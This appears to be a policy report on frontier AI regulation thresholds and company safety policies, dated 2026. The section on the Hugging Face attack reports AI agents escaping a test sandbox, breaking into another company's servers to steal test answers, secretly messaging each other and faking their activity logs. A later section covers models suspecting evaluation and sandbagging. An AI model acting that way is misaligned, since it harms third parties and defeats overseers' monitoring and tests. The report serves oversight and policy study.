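| SB 1047 (California) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training costs | All developers of such models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first passed | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute costs | Over $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models | Passed in June 2025, later amended |
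| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Discussion draft of 2026 |

SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act based their full duties on how much a developer spent, whereas the later bills base theirs on how much it earns. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on compute to train a single model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and has $20 million in sales. The first two bills would have imposed their full duties on it. Under SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it, the start-up owes only the basic duties, although a company with a hundred times its revenue would owe the full duties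 for a model of the same size.

The federal draft would go further and exempt the start-up completely, because a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. During that time, California could not enforce even its basic duties on the start-up, to the extent that they regulate development.

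A $100 million spending test eventually stops covering models of a given size, even if legislators don't change the law, because the same money buys more FLOP as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts each year for inflation, and AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that this included its $10 million test for fine-tuned models. Still, a company's spending on training is a better indicator of its ability to build a dangerous model than its sales are.

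The bills also became milder. SB 1047 put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the original RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. In New York the governor can negotiate changes with legislators before signing a bill, and KPMG notes that the final act differs substantially from the version legislators passed. Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53 and removed a clause on distilled models.

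CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine frameworks and found that the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones that resemble existing industry practice had passed. The same pattern may also explain the common threshold, since most companies are far below both lines and have little reason to fight such a law, and the few above them already publish safety frameworks.

Illinois is the exception to the softening, since it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as a coordinated set in which California provides transparency, New York provides incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois provides audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. That makes compliance simpler, but any mistake in the definitions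 applies in all three states. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside all three laws, so the Illinois audit does not make up for a gap in California's scope.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different solution in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would select companies by a feature such as yearly spending on AI research and development, and then regulate their conduct even if none of their models had crossed a threshold.

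They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, as reasoning training made obvious. Such changes in method affect a company's total AI spending less. If a developer moves half its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or from one large model to five smaller ones, its total spending stays the same.

The other part concerns dangers that can arise without a release, such as someone stealing a model's weights or a developer losing control of a model it uses only internally. These dangers depend on the company's security and management, which are much the same for all of its models. A rule for the company can cover its security and management continuously, while a rule tied to a model's release comes too late.

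SB 53 already does this in part, since it requires large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally. But its company-level duties begin only once a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the law keeps the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to remove. It also uses revenue, which fits their argument less well than spending. Bommasani and colleagues had been skeptical of generic size measures for a similar reason.

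Regulating by company could miss a dangerous model built by a small firm. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The weakness matters less if lawmakers mainly want early warning of each new ability, and a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP can also miss such a firm. Lowering the threshold would catch more small firms but burden start-ups again. The best answer is probably to cover any developer with either a very large budget or a model that shows evidence of a dangerous ability, although somebody would then have to look for that evidence in small firms' models.

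### The attack on Hugging Face

The first serious case for the state laws arose from an internal cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. Between June and July 2026, agents in the test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, trying to steal the answers to the test.

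Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported further details from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He did not explain which part of the test it had failed. There are two candidates. A developer must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, so the model could have had too little training compute. Or the event may not have been a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four kinds:

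- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

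The incident caused no known deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so it doesn't fit any of the first three kinds, however much compute OpenAI used to train the model. Losing control of hundreds of agents that then attack another company doesn't count unless someone is hurt.

The fourth kind comes much closer to fitting this episode. Faking activity logs looks like deception against the developer's monitoring. The agents were in a test of hacking skill, and one can reasonably argue that nobody had designed it to elicit tampering with logs. The remaining condition is that the episode showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. The law sets no measure for this, and the developer judges it first because it has to decide whether to report.

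So the definition of an incident is the more likely point of failure. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That remark concerns the kind of event, and neither official's reported statement mentions compute. The evidence is not conclusive, because at the same hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean levels of threat, but she could also have meant compute.

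Even if the model was below 10^26 FLOP, a lower compute threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable. Someone would also have had to judge that it met the fourth description. A different definition of loss of control would have mattered more, and the earlier bargaining visibly affected this, because legislators had narrowed the bill to require actual harm for some kinds of incident.

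Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good argument, because that bill counted incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured, including a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested. The federal draft would also drop the requirement of actual harm. But it leaves out deception of the developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so agents that faked their logs without escaping might not count.

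Because no report was required, the public learned about the attack from OpenAI and from outside investigators it chose to admit. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

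In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company was already large enough, by any sensible measure, to be subject to the full set of duties. Covering the right developer does little good if the duty that matters applies only above a second, much higher threshold.

### California's November review

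Two documents took up the problem in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later laws. It lists the choice of companies among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and it calls on the state to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On this view, the Hugging Face case is a failure, because a law meant to collect evidence did not collect the most important evidence of its first year.

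The state's own review came eight days later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would take over from companies in setting baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incident. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its successors.

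Covering "all AI companies" would be a large change from a law that imposes its main duties on a handful of developers. Taken literally, the phrase removes both the compute threshold and the revenue test for the baseline, so a five-person start-up would have to comply. But the announcement also describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that the heavier duties would still need a threshold, though it gives no figure for compute or revenue. A baseline without a lower limit is workable if compliance is cheap, as it might be for a duty to report serious incidents. Independent testing at every stage is expensive, and requiring it of every company would create the burden that the revenue test was meant to prevent.

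These are recommendations for now. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement them. SB 53 separately requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

### Most Claude models fall below the line

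That review will have to account for a disclosure in December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he counted compute the way SB 53 does, most of those models are not frontier models under the law of California, New York or Illinois.

Anthropic is not a small developer. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim and colleagues reported, and one model above the threshold is enough to make it a large frontier developer. But SB 53 does not require transparency or incident reports for Claude models below the threshold, and the required safety framework need not apply to them. Anthropic may do all of this voluntarily, though the law was supposed to make it compulsory for the leading companies.

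The disclosure is the best evidence so far for Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. Anthropic, a leading developer, released mostly models below 10^26 FLOP in 2026, even though Epoch AI had estimated in mid-2025 that Claude Opus 4 was slightly above that threshold. Epoch AI called its estimate speculative. A rule that applied to the company would have covered all of the 2026 models.

### The dispute over 10^25

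Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized this threshold on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and warned that it would reach smaller firms and independent developers. He argued that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily and would gain an advantage over their rivals. Anthropic responds that it would bear most of the burden itself.

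McCandlish disclosed that "most" of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The proposed line is less than ten times lower than the compute used for those models, rather than a hundred times lower. Sacks may still be right about the very largest models. But if leading companies mostly sell models far smaller than their largest, the largest ones are a poor guide to where the line should go.

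Whether start-ups would be covered depends on how the law defines a large developer, so the disclosure doesn't settle the question. Under SB 53's revenue test, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt from the large-developer duties whether the compute threshold was 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. If the law had no size test, Sacks would have a strong point. Epoch AI had already found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for such a training run cost only about $7 million in 2024.

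The figures for Claude partly support Anthropic's claim about its own burden. Lowering the threshold would bring in Claude models that now fall outside it, unless they are also below 10^25 FLOP, so the company is proposing duties for its own products. Whether it would carry *most* of the total burden depends on how many models its competitors have between the two thresholds, which the Claude figures don't show. The figures also don't rebut Sacks's argument about competition, because a company can pay the largest share of a cost and still benefit if an audit it can easily afford would take a tenth of a smaller rival's budget.

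## Capability triggers in company safety policies

Compute thresholds and revenue tests can miss dangerous models and companies, respectively, because neither measures what a model can do. AI companies' own safety policies start from a model's capabilities. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a list of capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

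Three of these policies matter most here. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version, took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and a year later OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, maintains the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic wants risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

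All three policies are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but that framework can be a different document from its voluntary policy. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California law and the EU's code of practice. A company could therefore depart from its voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

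### From a threat to a safeguard

Biological weapons are a good example of how the policies work, because all three companies cover them. A company starts with a threat scenario, such as a few people with some scientific training who want to cause a pandemic but lack the practical knowledge. It then writes the trigger, which describes the ability that would make this scenario more likely.

| Company | Who receives the help | What the help amounts to |
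| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" them to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Google (wording of version 3.0, September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

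Each trigger depends on a term that has no direct measure. Suppose one in 1,000 novices would succeed without the model and three in 1,000 with it. The model triples the success rate, but 997 still fail. The company decides whether that counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

The comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on entirely new weapons. Fixing the year matters because if a company compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any of them setting off the trigger.

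Anthropic's threshold for new weapons shows that companies can write more exact triggers. The model must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Evaluators may disagree about whether a model meets this description, but they know which capability they are assessing.

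Testers cannot directly check whether a model can help people build a weapon, since that would mean helping volunteers build one. They use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials in which volunteers write a plan with or without the model. These tests miss things, and models keep improving between tests, so the company needs a safety margin.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical safety margin. The company would repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and the tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. In theory, a model that passed one round therefore could not become dangerous before the next. In a 2024 entry on its policy page about the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its methods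 could not predict such a margin with confidence. The 2024 version of the policy replaced the number with informal estimates. Google DeepMind instead applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some domains.

After the tests, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), controls on who may bypass them, and protections against theft of the model.

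These safeguards are needed. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that the company had shut out several accounts whose activity could have supported weapons development. But safeguards can also fail unnoticed, and even a trigger that works perfectly is worth little if its safeguard is off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, and it changed its earlier risk rating as a result.

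### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On 22 May 2025 it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4. The trigger was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did.

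Anthropic described one of the tests in the model's system card, the technical report it publishes with a new model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. A group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, 1.7 times as much as the internet-only group.

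Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that an improvement of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Claude Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger and activated the safeguards. It left Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to show that the danger was absent, and the model got the stricter safeguards if this was uncertain. Instead of deciding whether the model's help was "significant", Anthropic had to decide whether the model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. That term is no more precise, but a mistake in applying it was more likely to lead to unnecessary safeguards than to missing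 ones.

Caution also caused fairly little disruption in this case. The new filters covered a narrow range of weapons topics, most customers had no reason to notice them, and Anthropic released the model the same day.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security half of the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it when it was about to be bound by the standard.

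OpenAI faced a similar doubt about a model's hacking ability in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. Under its framework, a "high" capability requires safeguards before release, while a "critical" one also requires them during development. Doubt about a critical capability can therefore affect work inside the company as well as the product.

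### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, a complete rewrite, dropped that promise. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) said the rewrite kept what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

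The policy now lists two sets of measures for each capability. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is harder to meet, because even a well-funded attacker should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

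Anthropic replaced the old promise with a requirement to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals against which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also stopped listing safeguards for future capabilities because it had found such lists too rigid. A developer should now make a "strong argument" that its models are safe, though Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

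Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

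It kept two conditional promises to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

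Neither condition is easy to meet. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether one of them applies, and companies have commercial reasons not to show each other their unreleased models. The promises also don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

Critics think the revision removed the part of the policy that mattered. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision, and the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The collective action argument is also a problem because every developer can use it. If each company continues because the others would, none stops, and a capability trigger that was supposed to halt development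 leads only to a report.

Anthropic's Risk Reports have some value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be skeptical of them, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming information it had no obligation to reveal. But a reader who learns of a danger from a Risk Report cannot make the company act on it.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

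The hardest case for the revised policy arose within nine months and concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set a threshold that is met if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second test requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they did during the best extended period before such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to keep accelerating.

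"Twice as fast" has an exact meaning here. If effective compute normally grows by a factor g in a year, then an acceleration by a factor a means that it grows by

g^a.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so the combined yearly growth factor, g, is 9. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9^2) in one year, as much as in two ordinary years. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

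The evidence for judging the threshold became weaker as the models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Some of the evidence came from surveys. METR distrusted these in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* because its own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. By August, ai.rud.is noted, Anthropic's best task-based tests had "saturated", meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic still held that it had not met the threshold, but was "less confident" than before.

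Anthropic then relied on estimates of the overall pace of progress. Its public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator. With Anthropic's example numbers, that means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart.

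METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same policy and METR's public findings that the threshold had been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence.

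On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect".

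Allowing forecasts makes sense for this danger. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had in the past recognised one only afterwards. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner adds that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a fair concern about a technology it considers dangerous. Still, the public has to trust Anthropic about which models it expects and how fast they will improve.

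Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. At this stage, Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical development work, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically and submit its reports to outside review. Its promises to delay would apply only if it also had the required evidence about its competitors.

Yet three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A clarification in April 2026 had confirmed that the company may pause even when its policy does not require it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)"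 to hold a model back. The old policy would have tied the decision to pause to a capability and a missing safeguard, but under the new one Anthropic chose to pause and can choose when to resume.

### How far the tests can be trusted

A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Allowing several attempts can turn a fail into a pass, because a model that fails almost every time may still succeed once in 50 attempts. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

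Its first policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation to try to guarantee enough effort. For a model at California's threshold, that would have been 10^24 FLOP, which an auditor could check. Since 2024, the policy has been that testers should match the effort they expect from real attackers. This describes the aim better, because a fixed budget is a poor measure of skill, but it gives an auditor less to check.

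A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Such suspicion can undermine a capability test if it leads the model to sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse than it could, for example to avoid restrictions.

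The 96% figure does not show that any model hid an ability. But the Institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Testers are therefore less likely to catch a model that holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but says this could be wrong if the models are hiding more ability, or are aware of testing more often, than Anthropic believes.

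If a policy resolves doubt in favour of caution and no test can rule out an ability, every new leading model sets off the trigger, and the trigger no longer separates one model from another. Anthropic has already gone some way in this direction. When it could no longer confidently rule out the AI research threshold, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is sensible, but it replaces a capability trigger with a general duty for the most advanced models.

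### Companies that write and apply their own triggers

The company that applies a trigger can also rewrite it. Anthropic introduced a new definition of its AI research threshold in February 2026, then changed it in April and July. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which steady progress does not show. The July change took effect one week before the date that Anthropic's August report covered. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, and it declared the threshold met four months later. But an outsider checking whether the company kept its commitments has to establish which definition applied on which day.

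OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a category of danger and described a "critical" model as one that could convince almost anyone to act against their beliefs or interests. The 2025 version dropped the category because, according to the company, persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the same revision, called the new structure more sensible but criticized OpenAI for not stating how certain it must be that its safeguards work. Without that, the post argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company can set an ambitious trigger and still keep most of its freedom if it leaves the standard for safeguards open.

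Google's framework has a similar weakness, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Frontier Risk welcomed the new capability levels and stronger security, but found the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

Outside review helps more than these complaints might suggest. Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. If a report on highly capable models has significant redactions, Anthropic must also show the full version to an outside reviewer, who may publish disagreements. METR told the public that the acceleration figure was close to two, although it could not publish most of the evidence or overrule Anthropic's conclusion. The annual outside compliance check covers whether Anthropic followed the procedures in its policy, but not whether its judgements are right. Anthropic thinks third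 parties should eventually decide which developers have to make safety arguments and which arguments are good enough.

### Closer to the danger than compute

Despite these faults, a capability trigger describes what people are worried about. If a developer uses distillation or reasoning training to give a small model a dangerous ability, the model can set off the trigger however few operations went into it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models, including the many Claude models that seem to fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws, so the voluntary policy is broader than the legislation in this respect.

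A capability trigger also indicates which safeguards to use. Anthropic could keep its ASL-3 filters narrow because they followed directly from the weapons threat. An engineer who knows only that a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train cannot tell whether to filter questions on viruses or restrict access to hacking tools.

Capability triggers make it harder to predict which rules will apply to a model, because the tests can't be run until the model exists. The ASL-3 decision shows that even a numerical result may not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Lawmakers who want to use capability triggers could have someone other than the developer run the tests, but outside testers would also face saturated benchmarks and models that may detect that they are being tested.

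## Proposals to regulate by capability and by research activity

Companies can change the capability triggers they set for themselves. One remedy is to put such triggers into law, and in the second half of 2026 several people proposed ways to do it. Others wanted to limit the research that makes models more capable.

### A federal definition that changes with the technology

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who criticized the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a piece for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to assign the definition of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and update it regularly. The definition could then include a small distilled model that was dangerous enough and exclude a large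 but harmless one. A single federal definition would also address her worry that existing legal definitions will diverge.

Maldonado wants the definition to pick out dangerous capabilities and cover relatively few models. These aims will conflict. Suppose CAISI defines a frontier model as one that can break into well-defended computer systems without help. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is only months behind the leading models in this area. Many models might therefore meet the definition within a year or two. CAISI could let the category grow, or it could raise the threshold and exempt models that are as dangerous as before. Raising the threshold makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime.

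Somebody also has to decide whether a model meets the definition. Developers know their models best but have an interest in the answer. CAISI could run the tests itself, though it would need access to models before release and enough staff to test every plausible candidate. Europe's experience suggests that a legal right to access is not enough. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Commission's AI Office still has to work with definitions that companies partly set, because they choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without dictating them. Independent auditors are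 another option, but Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

"Regularly" could mean every month or every three years. Frequent updates keep the definition current but make planning harder for developers. If CAISI revised the definition each January, gave six months' notice and applied it only to training runs that began afterwards, a model that took three months to train would be judged on completion by a definition at least nine months old. Without notice, a developer could start training under one definition and finish under another. Even with long notice, a developer would not know whether an untrained model will qualify, so duties that apply during training would still need a compute threshold or a forecast.

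### The harm bar in Anthropic's draft bill

Lawmakers could instead ask how much harm a model threatens. Anthropic took this approach in a confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP concerns which large developers have duties, whereas the harm bar determines when the government may block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to meet three conditions:

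- It is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

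The numbers come from California's SB 53, under which officials can count an incident's casualties after it happens. To block a model, the government would have to predict them. A prediction needs a probability as well as an amount of harm, but the bar specifies only the amount. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) and another is almost certain to cause 40. The second model falls below the bar, and a court might find that the first model's risk is not "imminent".

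TechSpot joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable, but any numerical threshold excludes harms just below it. The word "imminent" is more troubling, because a dangerous capability can go unused for months. If the Commerce Department had to show that somebody was about to use a model to build a weapon, it might have to wait until very late to act. But a mistaken order could cost a company billions of dollars, which is a reasonable argument for involving a judge and asking for strong evidence.

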